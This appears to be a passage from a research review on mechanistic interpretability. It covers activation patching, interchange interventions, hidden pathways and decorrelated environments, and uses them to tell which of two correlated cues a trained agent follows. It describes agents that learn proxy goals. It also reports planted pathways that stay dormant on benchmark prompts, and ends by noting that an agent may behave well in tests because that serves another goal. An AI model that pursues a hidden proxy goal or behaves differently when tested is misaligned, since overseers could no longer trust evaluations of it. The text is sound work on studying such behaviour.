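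The two methods give different answers for perfectly correlated cues. Treat a and b in the small network as input features, and suppose they average 3 in the data. At (5, 5) the output is 2 above average. For a linear model, the interventional method multiplies each feature's weight by its distance from the average, which credits the cheese with 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and the corner with 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Under the observational method, revealing either cue also reveals the other, so whichever is revealed first gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each cue gets 1, whatever the weights are. Only the interventional method distinguishes a cheese-follower from a corner-follower, by evaluating the network at states like (5, 1).

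Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the interventional and observational methods suit different purposes. They trained a linear model to predict deaths from four features in a health survey of 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation, the observational method gave it credit, although it was not an input to the model. They also modelled loan defaults and tested which explanation would better help applicants lower their predicted risk. Changing the features that the interventional method ranked highest reduced that risk much more than changing those the observational method ranked highest. But the observational method was better at finding the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. A researcher who wants to know which cue an agent follows is like the loan applicant, because the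 question is about the model.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, reply that the data don't determine a unique formula for a model. If a − b is zero throughout the data, anyone can add a multiple of it to the output without changing any prediction on that data. Adding 0.3 × (a − b) to the small network changes its weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 1 and 0. Similarly, Frye and colleagues took a network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 and trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one on 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex still fell to zero, so an auditor who relied on that value would think the bias had gone.

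A defender of direct evidence can answer that the two networks do differ. The second could make nearly the same predictions from features that correlate with sex, and it would behave differently from the first if those correlations broke down. That difference matters little for auditing today's predictions, but it is central to predicting what an agent will do when two cues separate. The observational method can't help with that, because it gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on the data.

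Frye and colleagues' second objection is harder to answer. A network may behave erratically on combinations of features unlike its training data, and the interventional method averages that behaviour into its result. In one test, they built outliers in which five of 20 features broke the usual correlations, then used each method to identify the five. The interventional method failed to identify them correctly in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two thirds when the data had the most. Its random combinations broke the same correlations, so the model classed many of them as outliers too.

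Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, isolated this problem. They started with a model whose output equalled the first of two correlated features (correlation 0.85). They then added five times the second feature to the output, but only outside a region containing about 99.9% of the data. The altered model still had a test error of zero. The interventional method had given the first feature more credit at all 500 points before the change, but afterwards it gave the second feature more credit at over half of them.

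Their remedy keeps the interventional method but ignores combinations outside the region where the data lie. With this restriction, the second feature ranked higher at only about 10% of points. But the remedy can't help when two cues are perfectly correlated, because the data then lie on the diagonal and the method ignores every state in which the cues differ.

So the result of an edit can be a fact about the network and still depend entirely on a part of the function that makes no difference to the network's outputs on the data. Taufiq and colleagues changed that part deliberately. Ordinary training gives no direct feedback about it, so a researcher has to hope that what training did to the function on the data carries over to that part.

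### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Even if the later layers behave sensibly after an edit, the direct-evidence view also needs the measured effect to come from the edited component alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the effect usually comes from that component in combination with the rest of the network.

They compare two ways to patch the same component. A researcher can insert its value from run A into run B, or insert its value from run B into run A. People often treat these as two versions of one measurement, but they can give different answers. Write Y(a, b) for the output of the small network. The difference between the two effects is the interaction, which for runs at (5, 5) and (1, 1) is

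interaction = Y(5, 5) − Y(5, 1) − Y(1, 5) + Y(1, 1).

The original small network has no interaction. The version with the extra term, half the amount by which the gap between a and b exceeds 1, has a large one:

| Small network (w_a = 0.7) | Rise in output when a = 5 goes into (1, 1) | Fall in output when a = 1 goes into (5, 5) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| With the extra term | 4.3 | 1.3 | −3 |

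Dividing each effect by 4, the distance that a moves, gives the apparent weight on the cheese. For the altered network, this weight is 1.075 in one direction and 0.325 in the other. Patching in both directions is therefore an easy but incomplete check on any claim about which cue a network follows. A term that raises the output when a exceeds b, and lowers it by the same amount when b exceeds a, would distort both effects equally and leave the interaction at zero.

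Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction depends on how much the patched component changes between the two runs, how much the rest of the network changes, and how sharply the later computation curves between the states involved. The interaction is zero if the later computation is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) between those states, if the component and the rest contribute separately to the output, or if either of them doesn't change.

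Real language models often fail to meet these conditions. The researchers studied GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. They ranked its attention heads (components that move information between words) by the effect of patching, once for each direction between two prompts. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings in the smallest model were nearly identical (correlation 0.996). Another task required the model to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the second prompt had no repeated name, the correlation was 0.509 in the smallest model and 0.15 in the next larger one.

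Measuring a head's effect only by inserting its activation, or only by removing it, can be misleading, as one head on the names task shows. Inserting this head's normal activation into a run on the altered prompt raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.575, more than for any other head. Removing that activation from an ordinary run lowered the preference by only 0.294. Groups of heads also interact. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for the task lowered the preference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the preference for the right name when the 26 are working normally and lower it when they are not.

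Tests on artificial networks can hide this problem. Researchers sometimes check their methods on networks compiled from a known program, where they know the correct answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such networks, so a method that works on them may do worse on a trained network.

They treat the interaction as useful information, not as a reason to stop patching, because it shows when a component's effect depends on its surroundings. With two cues, the effect of moving the encoded cheese may depend on where the encoded corner is. This is likely true of the real maze agent, since its preference for the cheese varied with the cheese's distance from the corner.

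Smaller edits reduce the interaction, but they only measure how the network responds to small changes. In the altered small network, moving a from 1 to 1.5 raises the output by 0.35 and gives a weight of 0.7, because the extra term stays at zero. Moving a to 5 gives a weight of 1.075. Both weights correctly describe the same function. Which one is relevant depends on how far apart the cheese and the corner will be in the mazes the agent later faces, and the network's parameters contain no information about that.

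## The view that an edit can set off computations the network never uses

An edited network can give the expected answer by a route that it never takes on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after an edit. If moving the encoded cheese works through a hidden pathway, the agent's new destination still shows how the network responds to the edit, but it provides little evidence about how the agent normally decides where to go.

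### A patch that works through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network receives one number, x, and computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so

output = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

The network copies its input, x, to its output only through the last hidden unit, which we can call the carrier. The first hidden unit also records x, but it is unused because its output weight is zero. The middle unit is silent, meaning it is zero on every input, but it would affect the output if it were nonzero.

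Now take x = 5 as the source run and x = 1 as the base run. Copying the carrier's value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But a patch need not copy a single unit. It can copy a direction v, which is a weighted mixture of units scaled to length 1. The researcher measures how far each activation extends along v and adds the difference to the base run:

patched = base + (p_source − p_base)·v

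If v mixes the unused and silent units equally, then v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source run's activation has a component of 5/√2 along v and the base run's has 1/√2, so the patch adds the difference, (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0).

| Direction copied from x = 5 into x = 1 | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unused unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Silent unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
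| Equal mixture of the unused and silent units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

A patch works only if its direction differs between the two runs and can change the output. In the mixture, the unused unit differs between the runs, and the silent unit can change the output. The carrier still holds its old value, 1, and the output reaches 5 only because the patch set the silent unit to 2.

The mixture gives the right output for every pair of inputs, not just for 5 and 1. Distributed alignment search (DAS) selects directions by their effect on the output, so this criterion would not favor the carrier over the mixture.

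### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier researchers had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The signal travels in the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

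Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a block of 3,072 ordinary neurons that seemed to contribute little to the task. Its output weights compress its activation to 768 numbers, which are then added to the running total. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later, so the MLP can have many directions like the unused unit.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8 that would each switch the model's answer when patched between sentences differing only in name order. They then removed the part of each direction that later computation ignores, and patched again. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, measured in log-odds. At 100% the model is indifferent on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name. The last column shows the interchange intervention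 accuracy (IIA), which here is the share of answers that switched.

| What the patch copied | Preference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

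Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this reduction disappeared without the direction's ignored part, which cannot influence the output by itself. The small network would lead us to expect this if the ignored part supplies the difference between the sentences and the rest supplies the influence. Similarly, when the researchers patched 100 directions at once, the effect fell from 62% to 17% after they separated the ignored parts from the rest.

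The direction in the residual stream is Makelov and colleagues' success case. It kept most of its effect without its ignored part. "Ignored" here means ignored by three particular later heads, because every direction in the stream can affect something later in the network. The direction's cosine similarity to the one to which those heads' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the heads already known to produce the signal wrote to it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because all earlier information at a given word passes through it, so there is no parallel route around the patch.

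They also ran the search on an MLP with random weights and added to the real MLP's output the change that the patch produced. The direction they found had a stronger effect than the original. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the effect must come from the MLP's position between the heads that send the signal and those that receive it. They expect most MLPs in such a position to contain a similar direction.

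### Two descriptions of one network

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test with the ignored part removed would also wrongly fail the carrier's direction, (0, 0, 1). This direction is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the whole direction gives 5, but by their calculation, patching only the second part gives 1.8.

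That 1.8 depends on how the direction is scaled. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

This doesn't fix the test, at least in the small network. Without the part the network ignores, the deceptive mixture points in exactly the same direction as the carrier, so after rescaling it also gives 5. Without rescaling, the mixture gives 2.6 and looks better than the carrier. The test fails there because a network with one output responds to only one direction in its hidden layer, and copying that direction transfers everything. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can be informative there.

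The reply's more important argument is that the small network has two equally correct descriptions. If we rotate the axes so that one runs along the mixture, the three hidden numbers contribute x, −x and x to the output, so none of them is silent. For an input of 1, the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The patch changes one contribution from 1 to 5, which makes the output 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. It has separated two contributions that normally cancel, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the network.

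Makelov and colleagues had noticed the second description themselves. They prefer the first for GPT-2 because strong signals that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common, and because the direction turns up even in a random MLP. The second description would also have to combine numbers from the MLP with numbers from the attention heads, which seem to do different jobs. These reasons are sensible, but they rest on what is known about networks in general, and the patch itself doesn't show which description is correct.

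Cancellation may be less far-fetched when two cues always agree. Grant and colleagues describe a layer whose output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

in a network where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input. The natural activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. The sign has switched as if h₂ determined it, although h₁ and h₂ cancel on natural inputs and the other two numbers make the decision. The authors expect exact balances like this to be rare, but say that they could arise when the inputs vary in only a few dimensions. Two perfectly correlated cues reduce the number of dimensions in just this way. An agent could add the cheese's position in one place and subtract the corner's in another, and the two would cancel in every training maze.

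### How strong is the language-model evidence?

Wu and colleagues reproduced the main GPT-2 results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but they disagree about what the 4% means. They had found values around 85% in another language model, Alpaca, so they read 4% as a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring a patch's effect by how much of the model's preference it removes. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half the preference without meaningfully changing the model's behaviour.

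On this task, GPT-2 favours the right name over the wrong one by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of the log-odds would still leave it favouring the right name by roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, so changing one of them will rarely switch the answer. The reply by Wu and colleagues contains evidence for this. When they searched each attention head in layer 8 separately, the IIA was 0% for every head, even though the layer's combined attention output reached about 48%. So a low IIA can't show that a component plays no part.

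Still, a researcher who relied on IIA would have rejected the MLP direction. The GPT-2 experiment is good evidence that a search can produce a partial effect through a hidden pathway, but it doesn't show a highly successful patch that turned out to be spurious.

Makelov and colleagues found more successful patches in a second experiment, on facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished when they removed the ignored part of the direction or copied the whole MLP activation. But they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that many directions could make the model return one known answer, and that a proper test would use facts that were not used in the search. The two sides later moved closer together. Geiger, an author of the reply,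 became a co-author of the original paper's conference version. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset.

More recently, Liu's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* showed that a high success rate does not rule out this problem. Liu planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. Because Liu had planted the pathways, Liu knew exactly which patches relied on them. In a task about gender, when certain kinds of pathway were present during the search, between 81% and 100% of the successful DAS patches worked mainly through a planted pathway. DAS still succeeded when Liu barred it from the part of the activation that the model actually used, again mostly through planted pathways.

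The search rewards any direction that produces the right output, and a planted pathway can make such a direction easy to find. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training creates pathways that make it this easy.

### Leaving the natural activations is common

Researchers can't just reject every edit that leaves the set of natural activations, because this would also rule out innocent edits. In the copying network, every input produces a state of the form (x, 0, x), so the deceptive patch to (3, 2, 1) and the innocent patch to (1, 0, 5) both leave the natural set. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the activations that inputs can produce, but that is true only when a patch copies a whole activation rather than part of one.

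A rule against edits that produce activations outside those seen in training would exclude every edit that separates two perfectly correlated cues, even those that work through the network's usual computations.

The rule would also reject a great deal of existing research. Grant and colleagues proved that swapping coordinates can take a point on a disc to √2 radii from its centre, and they then checked three methods on language models from the Llama family:

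- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two groups of activations.
- Sparse autoencoders rebuild an activation from a few active components.
- Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how large a part of the activation to copy.

They compared the edited activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far, on average, the points in one cloud would have to move to form the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. This was true even for the sparse autoencoder, which was used only to reconstruct the original activations.

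The paper doesn't conclude that the methods are invalid. An edited activation's distance from the natural activations shows that the later layers receive unusual input, but not whether they respond to it in an unusual way.

### One edit, two routes to the same answer

To show how an unusual response can go unnoticed, Grant and colleagues constructed a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Its activation has four numbers, which feed into three units:

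u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

u₂ = h₂ − 0.5

u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative. The network adds the three outputs and answers A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural activations, and u₃ is zero for all four.

The edit is a mean-difference patch. Class A activations average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and class B activations average (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class B activation should change the network's answer to A.

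| Input | Activation | (u₁, u₂, u₃) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The edit makes the network classify both B1 and B2 as A, with the same totals as real class A inputs. For B2, the change goes through u₁, which also responds to A1. For B1, it goes only through u₃, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as successes for the same mechanism.

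Grant and colleagues then moved the edited B1 activation to the nearest mixture of A1 and A2. The unit u₃ became inactive and the answer returned to B, which they took as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural activations. The result supports a weaker conclusion, because the edited B2 activation moves to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is zero. Its answer is no longer A either, even though it had reached A through an ordinary unit. Pulling an edit back towards natural activations can therefore remove effects that depend on ordinary units as well as effects like the one through u₃. The mixture isn't a natural activation either, because no input produces it.

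### A change that appears only in some contexts

An edit can also do something that the researcher's tests happen not to reveal. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the same network with a third class, C, and a number v that represents the context. The network now computes three scores and picks the highest:

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + v − 1

After the edit to B1, u₃ is 0.5 and the other two units are zero. With v = 0, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5. The network breaks ties in favour of the earlier class, so it answers A and the edit looks successful. With v = 0.9, the score for C rises to 0.4 and the network answers C. The context alone would not have caused this, because u₃ is zero on any natural input and v = 0.9 then leaves the score for C at −0.1.

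A researcher who tested the edit only with v below 0.75 would miss the problem. In the maze, the context might be the maze's size or wall layout. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting how far the edited activations stray in ways that can affect later layers, but they accept that nobody can test every context.

### When an unnatural activation does no harm

Some departures from the natural activations make no difference to anything the researcher cares about. If a weight matrix W turns a change d into zero, then

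W(h + d) = Wh + Wd = Wh,

and everything after that matrix proceeds as if the change had not happened. The unused unit in the copying network is an example, since setting it to 100 would leave the output as it was. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from a single matrix to all the later layers together. A change is null for a set of activations if adding it to any of them leaves the final output the same.

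In their next example, a network encodes two variables, a and b, that vary together. Natural inputs produce either (4, 3) or (1, 1), and the later layers use the exact value of a but only the sign of b. Copying b from the second kind of input into the first gives (4, 1), a pair that never occurs naturally. Since 3 and 1 are both positive, the network behaves exactly as before. The edit breaks the correlation without activating anything new.

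This case is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate the cheese from the corner, because it shows that unusual combinations don't always disrupt a network. The edit supports the claim that the difference between b = 3 and b = 1 doesn't matter when a is 4, but not the broader claim that the network ignores b, because a negative b might change the output.

Grant and colleagues argue that this is true in general, and that no list of harmless departures could serve every purpose. A change that later layers cancel is harmless if the claim is about the network's output, but it could mislead someone studying the individual multiplications inside the matrix, because those do change. A researcher might also make such a change on purpose, to check that it has no effect on the output.

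The same reasoning applies to the mean-difference patch. Both edited inputs confirm that adding the vector makes the network answer A, at least in the contexts tested. But the edited B1 is no evidence that the network normally recognises class A by the features that the vector changes. Makelov and colleagues draw a similar line for methods that edit a model's stored facts by changing its weights. Using a hidden pathway is fine if the only goal is to make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It would be a mistake, though, to infer from the edit's success that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

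For an agent trained on two cues that always agree, the usual claim is about what the agent would do if the cues disagreed. For that claim to hold, the edited agent must respond as it would in a maze where the cheese really was somewhere else. Showing that the edit changes the agent's destination isn't enough, but the agent doesn't have to compute exactly what it computed in training.

### Checks that reject too much

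Grant and colleagues suggest a procedure for telling harmless departures from harmful ones when any departure that can affect the output counts as harmful. The researcher takes the natural activations closest to the edited one, fits a flat surface to them, and finds the point on that surface nearest to the edited activation. The departure is the gap between the two. The researcher then adds this departure to many other activations and calls it harmless if the output never changes by more than a small tolerance. Grant and colleagues warn that this test can miss dormant changes.

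It has another drawback when two cues always agree, which the two-number maze network makes plain. The natural activations lie on the line a = b. The nearest point on the line to the edited state (5, 1) is (3, 3), so the gap is (2, −2). Adding that gap to any activation changes the output by

2w_a − 2w_b,

which is 0.8 when w_a = 0.7. The change is zero only if the network gives both cues equal weight. The procedure would therefore call the edit harmful for an agent that follows only the cheese, and for one that follows only the corner, although neither contains a hidden pathway. The gap it treats as contamination is the separation between the cues that the researcher set out to create.

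*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score other models' answers, includes a simpler automatic check. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to each component's ordinary activations and flags any patched activation too far from the centre. A flagged patch counts as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output, and as pernicious otherwise. If more than 30% of the components tested are pernicious, the library marks the result as unreliable.

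Such a check could be a useful warning, but the size of an effect doesn't show which pathway produced it. In the small network, the patch that copies the carrier has a large effect and produces a state far from any natural one, so the check could classify it as pernicious. A small effect might also come from a dormant change that would have a larger effect in another context.

Liu tests for the route more directly, with a measure that estimates how much of a patch's effect passes through a hidden pathway. The measure doesn't need examples already labelled right or wrong. Liu scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-route success above a randomly chosen right-route one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model, provided the pathway was visible as unusual activity in individual units. In the copying network, the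 silent unit's jump from 0 to 2 would be such activity.

Even a perfect detector of unusual activity would have trouble with perfectly correlated cues, because it needs a set of inputs to define what is usual. If those inputs are the training mazes, a unit that responds only when the cheese and the corner are in different places will look like a hidden pathway, even if it guides the agent whenever someone moves the real cheese. The extra term in the two-number network could be a hidden pathway or one the network uses, depending on whether any new maze would switch it on.

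## The view that an edit stands in for a new environment

Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can show whether the agent would actually use a suspected hidden pathway. On the third view of activation edits, the researcher wanted to know about those mazes all along, and an edit is at best a substitute for them.

The argument is a dilemma. When an edit puts the two-number network into the state (5, 1), either some maze produces that state or no maze does.

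Suppose one does. Write h for the layers up to the edited activation and g for the layers after it, so that the network's output for a maze x is g(h(x)). If a maze x′ produces the edited activation h*, then

g(h*) = g(h(x′)),

and the right-hand side is simply what the network does in x′. The researcher could have run x′ and skipped the edit. If no maze produces (5, 1), the network with w_a = 0.7 still returns 3.8, but that number doesn't describe the agent's behaviour in any maze it could meet.

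Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but parts of it appear in several places. In their online post about the maze agent, Mini and colleagues ask why subtracting the cheese vector isn't just an indirect way of deleting the cheese. They imagine a network whose hidden state is (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it. Subtracting the difference, (1, 1), from (1, 3) gives (0, 2), the state without cheese. They answer that the vector is computed from the mouse's starting square, so the subtraction no longer gives exactly the cheese-free state once the mouse has moved. The first half of the dilemma therefore holds exactly on the agent's first step, and only roughly after that. A reader of the post pointed out that the same subtraction on the raw pixels would erase the cheese from the picture, and he expected deeper layers to behave similarly as long as the network was still mostly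 decoding the image.

The second half is close to a worry that Grant and colleagues raise. Researchers who intervene on a network assume that the edited states are realistic for it, but they often don't test this, even in experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. When an edit works only by producing activations that don't occur naturally in the network, Grant and colleagues find it unclear what the result shows about the network's natural mechanisms.

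Some researchers openly use edits as stand-ins. *CausaLM* gives the example of a clinical note, which would be hard to rewrite in a different writing style. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) also turns the edited representation back into text. An encoder converts a text into a vector, and the researchers edit the vector to change a concept such as gender, which a text can convey in subtler ways than names and pronouns. One language model then generates a first attempt at a text that would produce the edited vector. A second model revises this text over several rounds, comparing the text's vector with the edited one each time.

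This lets a researcher partly test the dilemma. If the recovered text produces a vector close to the edited one, the researcher can run that text through the network instead of making the edit. If the text's vector is far from the edited one, either no text matches the edit or the method failed to find one.

### Finding the code already takes separated cues

A second argument is that before researchers can edit the encoded cheese, they must know which activations encode it and what values those activations should take. Mini and colleagues had to move the cheese to find their channels, and they tuned their edits to steer the agent. Tuning is sensible for controlling the agent, but it would spoil a measurement of how much the agent follows the cheese.

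In the small network with equal weights on the two cues (w_a = 0.5), a researcher might want to send the agent to 5 while the corner stays at 1. Setting a to 5 gives an output of only 3, but setting it to 9 gives 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. If they tuned the edit until it worked, they would settle on 9 and might conclude that the agent follows the cheese completely.

Patching avoids the tuning because it copies a value that the network computed itself, but that value has to come from a suitable input. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside language models, pairs each question with fixed counterfactual inputs and sets components to the values they would take on those inputs. The counterfactual for a multiple-choice question can be the same question with its answers in a different order. If a model was trained on questions whose answer was always option A, the reordered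 question already comes from the new environment.

Grant and colleagues' remedy for unnatural edits also requires natural activations with the combination of values that the edit is meant to produce. When searching for a variable's representation, they add a penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of those natural activations. They also tested a search that used only this penalty, on artificial data containing all ten combinations of two features. It reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 with the ordinary search to 0.007, and interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. Applying the remedy to the edit (5, 1) would require natural activations with the cheese at 5 and the corner at 1, but the training mazes produce none.

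Under this argument, editing is still possible when two cues always agree in the training data, but the researcher must learn from some other source how the network encodes a cue. That source might be an earlier stage of training in which the cues varied separately. A researcher who instead builds inputs that separate the cues can also just watch what the agent does with those inputs.

### What a new environment reveals

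In experiments first published in 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a coin game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Watching the agent therefore ruled out "go to the coin" as a description of what it was doing, but couldn't distinguish "go right" from "go to the end wall", because the two still coincided in every level.

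They separated these with another new environment, in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The critic, the part of the training system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and its estimates were no different when the coin was visible. One training run had therefore produced different proxies in the part that acts and the part that evaluates.

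A decorrelated environment separates only the cues that its designer varies independently, and others may still occur together. The results also don't always show that an agent follows one cue and completely ignores another. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than such an agent would, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

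### Training on the mazes that matter

Training in a new environment can also change the agent's goal, because the reward now favours one cue over the other. The number of levels that must separate the cues depends on the game and on how the training method picks levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, from 0.001% to 10%.

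Their first theorem shows why a small share may not be enough. Rewards are scaled so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1, and α is the share of distinguishing levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so on average it falls short of the best agent by at most α. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best score. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at the corner-seeking agent.

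In practice, quite a large share of levels had to separate the cues. With levels sampled at random, agents in a maze game modelled on one by Langosco and colleagues kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The share was also about 10% in a game about collecting keys to open chests, but 1% was enough when the proxy was a dish on which the cheese usually lay.

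The alternative is to choose levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that seeks the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will find the ones that separate the corner from the cheese, without anyone naming the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels.

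Existing methods only approximate this. In the cheese-and-corner game, every regret-based method produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of levels distinguished the cheese from the corner. The strongest combination replayed high-regret levels, made small changes to them, and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that the researchers tried.

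Without that calculation, the same method did worse than random sampling in the game with keys and chests. It had to estimate the best possible reward from the highest reward any earlier attempt had earned. Agents rarely earned much by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the most useful levels appeared to have little regret.

When none of the original levels distinguished the goals, the method could still succeed if its alterations could create levels that did. This makes it a serious rival to editing activations, because no one has to guess the proxy. It needs a simulator that can produce the right levels and reward the agent correctly in them, though a researcher who only wants to find out what an agent has learned doesn't need the reward.

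### Predicting the goal from other agents

Brown and Young offer a way to forecast an agent's choice without editing or testing the agent. Some of their maze agents trained on a single object, such as a red cross, so colour and shape were perfectly correlated. Others trained on one object and then a second. The researchers added 190 agents trained with distracting objects in the maze, and looked for a rule that would predict the choices of all 298 agents from their training histories.

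In their model, each feature has a learned value and a salience, which controls how quickly that value grows. A simplified case shows how the model divides the credit between two features that always occur together. Suppose all values start at zero, and shape has a salience of 1 and colour 0.5. After training on the red cross, each feature's share of the object's value is proportional to the square of its salience:

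share for shape = 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

share for colour = 0.5² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.2

A cross in a new colour is then worth 80% as much to the agent as the red cross, and a red object of a new shape is worth 20% as much. The shares add up to 1, like the weights w_a and w_b in the small maze network. The training reward fixes only their sum. The saliences determine the split, and they reflect the learner's biases.

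The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all the agents. When Brown and Young fitted these on agents with one stage of training, the model predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than all the simpler and more complex versions they tested. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, even though the order clearly mattered for some agents. All the agents had the same architecture and the same kind of task, so the saliences may not carry over to other networks.

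The forecast for an agent does not require testing that agent in a new environment, but Brown and Young could estimate the saliences only because they had tested other agents on objects that separated colour from shape.

### When nobody can build the environment

The most practical reply to the dilemma is that researchers may be able to make an edit even when they can't build the environment. Running a new input instead is good advice for mazes, which are easy to redraw. It's less helpful when the input would be a clinical note in another doctor's style, or a situation that a system will first encounter after its release.

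Behavioural tests also have trouble with more complicated agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that such tests can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant, pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly, and if the observer can design environments for it. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. An agent may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or behave well in one because that serves some other goal.

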